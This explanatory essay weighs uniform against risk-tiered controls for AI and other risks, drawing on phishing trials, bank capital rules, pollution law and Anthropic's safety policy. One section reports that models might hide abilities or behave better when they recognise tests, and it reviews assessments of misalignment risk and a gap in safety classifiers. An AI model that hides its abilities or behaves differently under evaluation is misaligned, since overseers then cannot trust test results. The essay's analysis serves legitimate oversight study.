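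The EU AI Act says that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking. These questions are sensible, but an employer could answer yes to all of them while its overseers still miss most errors.

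A more direct approach is to test the reviewers. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents used in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs evaluation, including its timing, effectiveness and ways of failing. The retailer could cheaply do this by adding 50 dangerous answers to the cleaning assistant's review queue, much as the government's undercover testers tried to get past airport security. The control would be working if reviewers caught 45 of them, but if they caught only five, the thousands of approvals on file would be weak evidence that the approved answers were safe.

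### What eight employees thought of the rules

Staff who carry out a control often have opinions about whether it helps. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training. Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner from the company considered 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and charted their ideas for meeting each one by effort and impact.

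The developers rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, a corner of the chart labeled "Money Pit." They said they already looked for risks whenever they tested or debugged the product, and they thought the formal process mainly served auditors. They rated automatic event logging, which the law requires for high-risk systems, much more highly. They already wanted those records to trace errors that customers reported.

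The startup already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI, but knowledge of AI governance had been mostly in one officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. This is a small example of the gap between official procedures and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described, although nobody measured whether it made the product less safe.

The workshop is weak evidence that documentation is only for show. It involved one company and eight people, and its organizer was both the company's AI governance officer and one of the researchers. The company's products were not in the high-risk tier, so the staff were rating duties that did not yet apply to them. They also rated impact from a developer's perspective, and an auditor, or a worker injured after following the product's instructions, might value the documentation far more. The researchers followed the company's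 progress for eight weeks, too short a time to see whether any of the measures prevented harm.

The ratings are more useful as a warning about how people will carry out a control. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that staff engage properly with requirements that seem to help users or their own work, and treat the rest as box-ticking. If that is right, a uniform control that makes sense to one team could become box-ticking in another that can't see its purpose.

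### A trial of phishing training

The best test of a common corporate control comes from computer security. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organizations train all their staff to recognize them, partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated attacks in 2023.

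Every employee had to take an online security course once a year, and on average 83.7% were up to date when a fake email arrived. Those who had finished the course within the past month clicked on the links in these emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Completion was recorded, but there was no sign that the course reduced the harm.

This part of the study was not randomized, and it compared recent training with older training rather than with no training, so it could have missed a lasting benefit from the first time people took the course. But earlier research suggests that the benefits of such training fade within months, in which case people trained recently should have done better.

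The health system also used a second kind of training, a short lesson that appeared as soon as someone clicked on a fake link. The researchers could test this properly, because the health system had randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of the lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. Across all the emails, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The content of the email made much more difference:

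| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The lessons slightly reduced clicks, so they were not only for show. But if an attacker sent all 19,789 employees an email that fools 10% of untrained people, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would cut clicks from about 1,980 to about 1,640, and the attacker may need only one.

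One explanation is that few people paid attention. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were given one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful people to begin with, but employees who finished a text-only lesson showed no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive lesson itself helped.

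Unlike the annual course, these lessons were a crude risk-based control, because they went only to people who had just made a mistake. But they were poorly targeted, since a click in one month was not a reliable sign of who needed help. About 10% of employees clicked in a typical month, yet 56% clicked at least once over the eight months, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Concentrating effort on the riskiest cases works only if the organization can identify them.

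Other studies disagree about how much such training achieves. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary lessons did not help and may have backfired. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. The study did not test mandatory lessons. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that the benefit came from regularly reminding employees that phishing exists, and that they rarely read the material. If so, a one-line warning might help as much as a course.

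*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more positive, reporting that interactive training with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months at an organization with more than 1,300 employees. The whole workforce took part, so the figure compares employees with their own earlier results and not with an untrained group. Ho and colleagues wanted an untrained group because susceptibility can also fall when later emails are less convincing. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* did try to adjust for differences between months, and its result is a reason to improve the training before abandoning it.

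AI controls would be harder to test this way because unfair rejections are harder to count than clicks. But the trial shows that an organization can randomly vary a routine control without stopping its work. It also shows that an 84% completion rate is almost useless for judging whether the control protects anyone.

### Getting around the control

A control can also appear to work because the risky activity has moved elsewhere. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green points out that this gives an organization a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. The decision then falls outside the restriction, at least on a literal reading, but the person affected is no safer. European regulators have tried to close this gap by saying that token human involvement does not count.

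Avoiding a rule doesn't always defeat its purpose. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. This is legal and may protect New York applicants if the tools are biased. But it does nothing for applicants in other cities, who also never see an audit.

Inside a company, the equivalent is an employee who avoids a slow review or a ban by using an unapproved tool. Suppose the retailer blocks chatbots on its network. Its logs will record no chatbot use, even if some managers are pasting customers' complaints into a chatbot on their own phones. The ban may still do some good, because many employees will obey it. But the company can no longer see what the others are doing, and they may be the ones who most need guidance.

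The logs can't show whether such a ban reduces leaks of customer data, because they record only the activity that the ban stopped. The retailer could learn more by running anonymous surveys before and after the ban, or by checking whether its documents still contain text that only a chatbot would produce. It could also make the rule easier to follow, as San José did with its one-minute form.

### How to recognize a working control

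A high completion rate is not a sign of theater, since good controls also need people to carry them out. Other signs are more informative:

- **A bad system can fail.** Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared whether hiring tools had "passed," but they found no published audit in which it had failed one. This could mean that the tools were good or that employers withheld the failures. Giving the auditor a tool with a known bias would help settle it.
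- **Failure has consequences.** If the retailer's reviewers find that the screener rejects too many women, somebody has to be able to fix it or switch it off. Under Local Law 144, publishing the bad result is enough.
- **Exclusions leave a record.** An outsider can then look for systems that should have gone through the control.
- **Somebody measures the harm separately.** Ho and colleagues counted clicks instead of certificates. For a hiring tool, an employer could have experts reassess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the software's scores.

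A control that never finds anything is hard to judge. It may be useless, or it may deter problems because teams fix their systems before anyone checks them. The company can plant errors to test whether reviewers would catch a problem, but to estimate how many problems the prospect of review has prevented, it has to compare these teams with similar ones that don't face the review.

Very few studies directly compare uniform controls with tiered ones. The New York research had no comparison group, and the phishing trial compared different lessons with no lesson. Neither shows that a company would do better with risk tiers, and a company with a tiered policy could also accept an audit based on random scores. To compare the two approaches fairly, a large company could randomly assign some teams to a standard review and others to a tiered one, plant the same flaws in both groups' systems, and count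 how many flaws each review found per hour of work.

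## When does a uniform control make outcomes safer?

Until somebody runs that comparison, an invented example can show what the result would depend on. Suppose a company has 100 AI uses and 200 hours a year to review them. Ten of the uses are high-risk, and each would cause an expected 50 units of harm without review. The other 90 would cause 1 unit each, for a total expected harm of 590 units. Reviewers find the obvious flaws first, so each additional hour spent on a use removes less harm. After h hours of review, a fraction e^(−0.2h) of the use's harm remains, so each hour removes about 18% of what is left.

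If every use gets two hours, the remaining harm is

590 × e^(−0.4) ≈ 395.

If each high-risk use gets eleven hours and each of the others gets one, which also adds up to 200 hours, the remaining harm is

500 × e^(−2.2) + 90 × e^(−0.2) ≈ 55 + 74 = 129.

The tiered review leaves about a third as much harm for the same amount of work. Sorting the uses also takes time, but the company has enough time for it. If sorting took half an hour per use, the company would have 150 hours left for review. If it then spent six hours on each high-risk use and one on each of the others, the remaining harm would be about 224.

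Changing the assumptions shows how secure this advantage is:

| Assumption | Harm left by uniform review | Harm left by tiered review |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 395 | 129 |
| The company misfiles 5 of the 10 high-risk uses as low | 395 | 306 |
| It misfiles 8 of the 10 | 395 | 412 |
| It picks the ten "high-risk" uses at random | 395 | 441 |
| High-risk uses carry 10 units each and the others 5 | 369 | 380 |
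| Two hours remove 90% of the harm, less time removes none, and more time adds nothing | 59 | 140 |
| The same, but with only 150 hours | 590 | 82 |

A misfiled high-risk use gets one hour of review instead of eleven, so it leaves about 41 units of harm instead of 6. Even so, tiering leaves more total harm than uniform review only once the company has misfiled eight of the ten high-risk uses. The tiers can be this inaccurate because uniform review doesn't protect people much either, leaving about 34 units of harm from the same use.

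Tiering's advantage also depends on how unequal the risks are. With this division of hours, tiering does better than uniform review only if a high-risk use carries more than about 2.4 times the harm of an ordinary one. At a ratio of two, even the best division would only reduce the remaining harm from 369 under uniform review to about 359, and few companies would want to argue about categories for so small a gain.

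The last two rows concern how effort reduces harm. Some checks take a fixed amount of work and are worthless if the reviewer stops halfway. To find out whether a system exposes customers' data to the public internet, for example, a reviewer has to go through all its connections, and going through them again adds little. If the company has time to fully check every use, it should do so, because tiering would waste nine hours on each high-risk use and an hour on each of the others. If it has only 150 hours, giving every use an hour and a half achieves nothing. It should then fully check the ten high-risk uses and use the remaining time to fully check 65 of the others.

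The retailer's bias tests are more like the original example, since testers may still find a group of applicants in the tenth hour that nobody had thought to compare. It could therefore make sense for a company to make its data check uniform and its bias tests proportionate to risk. Nobody seems to have measured these curves for real AI reviews, so the choice depends on judgment about each type of check.

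### When a lower risk rating saves money

In the example, teams misfile tools by accident. But a team saves itself ten hours of review by filing its tool as low-risk, so most of the mistakes will probably be riskier tools filed as low-risk. Banks have had a similar incentive for years, and German data show how they responded to it.

International rules require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the 1988 agreement, Basel I, banks sorted their assets into a few classes, each with a fixed capital requirement. A loan to a financially strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one, so banks could earn more by choosing riskier borrowers within a class. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks take a more proportionate approach by using their own models to estimate each borrower's probability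 of defaulting within a year. Banks needed less capital for borrowers with lower estimates.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks systematically underreported risk under this system. Their evidence comes from its introduction in Germany, where supervisors had to approve a bank's models for each loan portfolio and couldn't examine them all at once. For several years, the same bank could therefore report risk estimates that determined its capital for some loans but had no effect on it for others.

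Imagine a toolmaker that borrows from two of these banks. Bank A holds the loan in an approved portfolio, while Bank B holds its loan in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the same thing, because a German company that defaults on one loan usually counts as having defaulted on all of them. If Bank A reports a 0.3% chance of default and Bank B reports 0.4%, a difference between borrowers can't explain the gap. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

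log(PD) = firm-year effect + bank-year effect + δ × approved + controls + error,

where PD is the reported probability of default and "approved" is 1 if the estimate came from a portfolio where it determined capital. The firm-year effect removes anything about the toolmaker in that year, such as a bad set of accounts. The bank-year effect removes a bank's general optimism or pessimism. The controls cover the size of the loan, its collateral and how much of the firm's borrowing came from that bank. What remains, δ, measures how much lower the estimates were when they determined capital.

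They were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, Behn and colleagues calculate that correcting an error of this size would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%. The underestimate was much larger for the borrowers who looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that about 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, but about 0.53% did. Across all the model-based loans, using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

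Banks first moved the portfolios for which they had the best models, but better models should have made the estimates more accurate, so this choice is unlikely to explain the underestimates. The researchers also looked at only the loans that had already moved, where the order could not matter. The underestimates were largest for borrowers with low estimates, where the capital formula is steepest, and at banks with little capital to spare. These were the cases in which banks had the most to gain. Banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

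The banks may not have falsified anything. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when their loans moved to the new system, and the underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers may have stopped recording unfavorable impressions that were hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Something similar could easily happen at the retailer. A product team that suspects its tool treats older applicants badly might not mention it if the form has no question about it.

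This is the best evidence for uniform controls. It shows that banks understated risk when lower estimates saved them money, but not that the old fixed requirement would have made them safer overall. The approved models understated how many borrowers would default, but they were somewhat better than the others at predicting which ones would. For a company with a fixed number of review hours, ranking the risks correctly matters more than estimating their exact size. If every team understated its risk by a quarter, the order of the queue would stay the same and the same tools would get the eleven hours. But if the teams with the most to gain understated it the most, as the banks did, the riskiest tools could drop down the queue.

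Supervisors also had to approve the banks' estimates before they counted, and banks had to validate the models every year. Most companies check their own teams' ratings of AI tools much less strictly. Vendors that classify their own products under the EU AI Act have a similar reason to choose the lower tier.

### Simple measures and scarce data

Risk ratings can also fail when everyone fills them in honestly, because there may be too little experience to base them on. Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, and the economist Vasileios Madouros made this argument about banking in their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*. They compared two measures of a bank's strength before the financial crisis. The risk-weighted ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The leverage ratio is the uniform measure because it treats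 all assets alike.

Among about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 failed or needed government help. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were lower by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points on average. Calculating the risk-weighted ratio could require a large bank to estimate thousands of default probabilities and other figures.

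The ranking reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted which would fail, while the leverage ratio was not a statistically significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Small banks may have simpler loans whose risk is easier to estimate. Or, because American regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, banks that wanted to take more risk may have met the minimum and bought riskier assets, which only the risk-weighted ratio would show.

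If the first explanation is right, companies should use detailed ratings for familiar AI uses with a long record, such as credit scoring, and cruder rules for new ones. If the second is right, the leverage ratio looked so good at the large banks partly because most of them were not yet trying to satisfy it. A simple measure can stop working once people have to meet it. The retailer's teams, for example, could satisfy a two-hour review while building riskier tools.

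Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a detailed formula needs. Their formula used five indicators, including asset quality, earnings and liquidity, to predict which American banks would fail. When they fitted it to 100 randomly chosen banks and tested it on others, it did worse than any one of the indicators alone, and even worse than assigning every bank the same chance of failure. When they fitted it to 1,000 banks, it did better than that constant guess but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. A formula with many parts can fit chance patterns in a small sample that don't hold for other banks.

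A company that has had three serious AI incidents has far less data to learn from than a sample of 100 banks provides. If it scores its tools on 40 weighted questions, the weights will be mostly guesswork, and a rule with one or two questions might sort the tools better. The retailer could ask only whether a tool helps decide something important about a person and whether it can spend money, and the control would still be risk-proportionate. The bank results favor simple measures over complicated ones in some settings, but they don't show that the applicant screener and the meeting summarizer should be treated alike.

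These results come from predicting failures, not from changing the rules and observing the effects. The large-bank results were also preliminary findings from research that others had not yet finished.

### What it costs to find out

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) defends blunt rules more generally. As Behn and colleagues summarize the argument, coarse regulation can be the best choice when more sophisticated regulation would be hard to enforce. For example, the retailer could forbid its refund agent to pay anyone between midnight and 6 a.m., when no staff are on duty. That would delay many honest refunds, but anyone could detect a violation from the payment time. A rule against "suspicious" refunds at night would be more precise but much harder to enforce.

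American lawyers long argued about the same problem in pollution law. Regulators often require every plant in an industry to meet a limit based on the best available technology, whether the plant is beside a city or on an empty coast. In *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that this approach wasted billions of dollars a year because it ignored how much harm each plant's pollution did and how cheaply the plant could reduce it. They wanted the government to limit total pollution and sell permits that companies could trade. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply would then cut more and sell its spare permits to one that couldn't.

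Howard Latin defended uniform standards the same year in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*. He mainly objected that critics compared uniform rules in practice with tailored rules in theory. A regulator that tailors a limit to each plant has to learn what the pollution does there and what it would cost to reduce. The company knows more about this than the regulator does and has reason to dispute the regulator's findings. Uniform standards require less information, are harder for companies to manipulate or delay, and are more likely to survive in court. A regulator with a small budget might therefore prevent more pollution with a crude limit that it can actually impose.

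Later events gave both sides some support. From 1970, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits for hazardous air pollutants based on their danger to health. The agency regulated seven in twenty years. In 1990, Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to start with limits based on what well-run plants already achieved, then examine the remaining risk. This is close to what Latin would have recommended, since the agency could act before settling how dangerous each chemical was.

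The same 1990 law created a market in permits for sulfur dioxide from power plants, much as Ackerman and Stewart had proposed, and it cut emissions at a lower cost than most people had predicted. Regulators could run the market because plants had to install instruments that measured their emissions continuously. Plants had flexibility over which of them made the cuts, but a ton of sulfur dioxide counted the same wherever it came from, so nobody had to estimate the harm from each chimney.

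AI has few instruments like these. A company can count an agent's payments automatically and easily apply stricter checks to larger ones, but it can't measure a hiring tool's unfairness that way. Latin's argument is strongest where a company would spend months arguing about a tool's risk before protecting anybody. It is much weaker where teams can sort most tools in half an hour. The retailer, for example, can tell without a study that applicant screening is riskier than meeting summaries.

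### People who look for the easy tier

Another weakness of risk tiers is that attackers who find out which cases get light checks can make their own case look like one of them.

Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at MIT, described this problem in *Carnival Booth* (2002). American airports used a computer system that compared passengers with a profile and selected some for closer searches. Passengers could tell whether the system had selected them, so a terrorist group could send its members on several harmless flights, see who was never selected, and use one of those people for the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss's analysis and computer simulations showed that choosing whom to search by profile could be less secure than choosing at random.

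For example, suppose a profile flags 80% of terrorists, always gives the same result for the same person, and every search catches the attacker. A lone attacker who hasn't tested the profile has an 80% chance of being caught. A group of ten that has tested it has an 89% chance of including at least one person who can get through (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it knows who that is. If the airport instead searched a random 10% of passengers, any attacker would have a 90% chance of getting through, however many test flights the group had taken. The profile is therefore far better than random searches against the lone attacker, barely better against the group of ten, and worse against a group of twenty.

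The attack works because the group can easily test the system, it can see the result, and a person who passes once will probably pass again. An airport could weaken the attack by changing its screening profile often or by hiding the result, for example by searching bags out of sight.

The retailer's refund agent has the same features. If it pays everything up to $100 automatically, fraudsters will learn to claim $99. Random checks of 10% of small refunds would catch only one false claim in ten, but someone who made 20 false claims would have only a 12% chance of avoiding every check. This is a uniform control because everyone who claims a small refund faces the same chance of a check, and it protects the company because customers can't influence that chance.

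The argument is much less relevant to meeting summaries, where nobody gains by deceiving the reviewers. It applies somewhat to the retailer's own staff. If the retailer fully reviews every tool with a budget above $50,000, staff may budget several projects at $49,000 to avoid the review. Reviewing a random sample of the smaller projects would make that less attractive.

### When the risk changes after approval

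A correct risk rating can also become wrong later. A team may connect an agent to new accounts, or employees may start using a writing assistant to rank job applicants. Uniform review might seem safer in these cases, since every use would already have had the same scrutiny.

The review-hours example suggests that this benefit is small. If one of the 90 low-risk uses became high-risk after its review, it would leave about 41 units of harm under tiering and 34 under uniform review. The difference is only 7 units, so 37 low-risk uses would have to change before tiering lost its overall advantage. Both figures are high because two hours of review is nearly as inadequate as one. The company would prevent more harm by noticing the change and reviewing that use for another ten hours.

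Risk-proportionate controls depend on reviewers being able to recognize a high-risk use. Even the developers of the most advanced AI models have trouble doing this with their own models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its Claude models can do. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it strengthened its security against theft of the model and added filters to block dangerous answers about such weapons. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at the lower safety level.

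This was still a tiered policy, but it had a uniform rule for the doubtful case. The filters also covered ordinary users of Opus 4, nearly all of whom had no interest in weapons. Covering them makes sense under the conditions above. Anthropic can't identify dangerous users in advance, and some of them will test the system for weaknesses. Once built, a filter adds little work per message, while a single mistake could do enormous harm.

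*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's strong biological safeguards among the measures that have been very costly to it commercially. A company that applied such strong safeguards to every uncertain risk would soon have many risks in its strictest tier.

The policy has since become more flexible. In the same article, Nathan Calvin complains that its third version drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Both may be right. A fixed commitment can force a company to stop because of a badly drawn threshold, but a flexible one leaves the decision to people whose company loses money by stopping, much as the German banks profited from their own low estimates.

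Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps with new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can correct a mistake, but outsiders may reasonably question a company that does so as its models approach the threshold.

Anthropic originally used the policy mainly against misuse by people, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions, is harder to place in a tier. Bowman and colleagues rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. The rating rose from "very low" to "low" in the August 2026 report, according to a blog post about the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Risk Report lists several ways its assessment could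 be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will understate the risk.

Outside reviewers have agreed with the ratings more than with the evidence for them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's claim that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. It agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

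Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar result in their October review, also for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though METR says the company redacted nothing and no conclusions changed.

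A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited abilities could be wrong for the next model, and the assessment methods might not reveal the change. In a November 2026 review of the August report's conclusions on automated research, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. But it found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR added that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure the full extent of their abilities.

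In this situation there is a good case for applying the stricter safeguards to every model near the line, as Anthropic did in 2025, instead of waiting for a test to settle the question. This approach requires safeguards that exist and keep working. Developers can filter requests about weapons, but nobody has a comparably simple filter for misalignment. Even the weapons filters can fail. The August report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that filters these requests, which the company had failed to notice for some time. According to the blog post, the gap lasted eleven months and led Anthropic to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

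## Can an organization make proportionate controls defensible?

Most companies can sort their AI tools by risk more easily than Anthropic can classify a frontier model. Their harder problem is justifying a light review to a jury, an auditor or a boss after a tool fails. Several designs could make this easier, including some with a track record in other fields and some that have only been proposed.

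### A floor under the tiers

A light review is easier to defend if the tool still had to pass some basic checks. An auditor can verify those checks without judging the risk rating, and the checks limit the damage if the rating was wrong.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is a floor of this kind for computer security. To be certified, organizations of every size need the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. The certificate lasts a year. Organizations can pay for a higher level, in which an outside tester checks the same five controls.

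In her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Feryal Clark, then cyber security minister, said the government could now prove that the scheme works, because certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. According to the NCSC, the government's cyber security center, the figure comes from the insurer that provides the free cover included with the certificate. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims among certified organizations than among those with the same policy but no certificate.

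Neither figure proves that the floor prevents attacks, because organizations choose whether to get certified. Users of the scheme told the evaluators that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. There is also a bias in the other direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that organizations improved their adherence to the five controls after damaging incidents, so the certified group may include many past victims. Still, carefulness alone would have to make an enormous difference to explain a gap of 80% or 92%, so the floor probably prevents some attacks.

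Technical studies support the same conclusion. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues randomly selected 200 known software flaws and worked out which affected four small firms. Of the 137 that affected at least one firm, the five controls would have fully mitigated 95 and partly mitigated 40. In 38 of those 40 cases, the firm would have had to wait for a vendor to release a fix. The 99% mitigation rate given in the government's evaluation seems to count these partial cases as successes. The researchers also assumed almost perfect implementation and left out phishing and targeted attacks.

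Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 breaches from a security company's incident reports. The five controls could have stopped most of them at the start. Once attackers were inside, the victims often needed more, such as backups and monitoring. This supports having stricter tiers above the floor, although a reconstruction can't show that a control would have been working when the attack happened. *Mind the security gap* notes that some British organizations suffered high-profile attacks while they held the certificate.

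The evaluation also gives companies a reason not to rely only on their own judgment of risk. It surveyed 53 organizations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international security standard, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organization can have a sophisticated security program and still lack some basic controls.

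A floor doesn't help organizations that don't adopt it. The Record reported that fewer than 1% of eligible British organizations held a certificate in early 2024. An employer can avoid this problem by requiring the floor for every AI tool. The bigger risk for an employer is that the floor grows. If staff add a question after each incident, a five-item floor can become the 30-question form it was supposed to replace.

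### Starting in the strict tier

Under a strict default, every new use starts in the high tier, and a team that wants lighter treatment has to show why. Teams can no longer save time by keeping quiet about a risk, because a tool stays in the slow queue until its team justifies moving it.

American law on medical devices has worked this way for decades. A device unlike anything on the market falls into Class III, the strictest class, even if it is fairly harmless. Since 1997 its maker has been able to use the De Novo process to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a lower class, by showing that lighter controls are enough. In 2018 the FDA used this process to assign Class II to IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA attached conditions that later products of the same type also have to meet, so their makers don't have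 to justify the lower class all over again.

The exit has to be reasonably easy to use. Until 2012, a company had to file a different application and be rejected before it could request De Novo, and few did. After Congress removed that step, the number of successful requests grew from a handful a year to dozens. Most makers of new devices avoid the question by claiming that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The hypothetical retailer's teams would probably try something similar by describing a new hiring tool as a feature of the approved writing assistant.

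The device rules show that a regulator can run a strict default for a long time, but not that it keeps patients safer than another default would. For AI tools inside companies, the design is mostly a proposal. The retailer could reduce the work it requires by justifying meeting summaries once and adding them to a list of pre-approved uses, so that no manager has to sign a separate waiver for each team.

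### Someone else assigns the tier

A team that gains from a low risk rating is a poor choice to assign it. The best evidence for using an independent rater comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

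The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much the re-checks alone achieved. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than risk. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a chatbot is "medium risk," but they should agree on whether it ranks people or can spend money. A re-check of an AI system will therefore work better if it covers the facts behind the rating.

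Some banks already separate these roles. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes one where an analytics team documents each model for raising credit limits, an independent unit reviews the documents, and internal auditors later check that everyone followed the steps. The article doesn't measure whether this arrangement prevents bad lending.

Re-checks deter false answers only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose a team saves ten hours of review by rating a risky tool low. Auditors re-check one low rating in ten and spot a false answer 80% of the time, so the team has an 8% chance of getting caught. If the only penalty is having to do the ten hours after all, a team that lies spends 0.8 hours on average, compared with ten for an honest team. The penalty would have to add more than 115 hours before lying took longer on average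 than honesty. A three-week delay to the launch would be about enough.

An independent rater will still lean toward high ratings, for the same reason that the operations manager orders needless reviews. The auditors should therefore re-check some high ratings too, and count unnecessarily high ones as mistakes.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment rates projects using arithmetic that an outsider can check. In the version the Government of Canada published in May 2026, the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about effects on people. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation and audit trails. A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has its raw score reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage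 of the maximum, determines the project's impact level.

The main requirements at each level, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive as it stood before June 2025, were:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software can make it | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software can make it | Written documentation | None |
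| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments also had to test for bias before launch, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The scoring makes the tiers easy to audit, but a one-point difference can change which controls a project needs. Suppose a project has a raw score of 49, or 29% of the maximum. With 61 safeguard points it stays at Level II and needs an expert review, but with 62 it crosses the 80% threshold, which lowers its score to 41.65, or just under 25%, and moves it to Level I, where it needs no expert review. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the department awards these points itself, and the project no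 longer gets the outside reviewer who might have checked whether the safeguards work.

The rule for missing information is worse, because a team that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. A team that never finds out whether its data are biased can therefore get a lower score than one that looked and found a problem. Departments do have to complete the questionnaire again before launch, when they should know more, but a strict default that gave unknown answers the highest score would easily fix the incentive.

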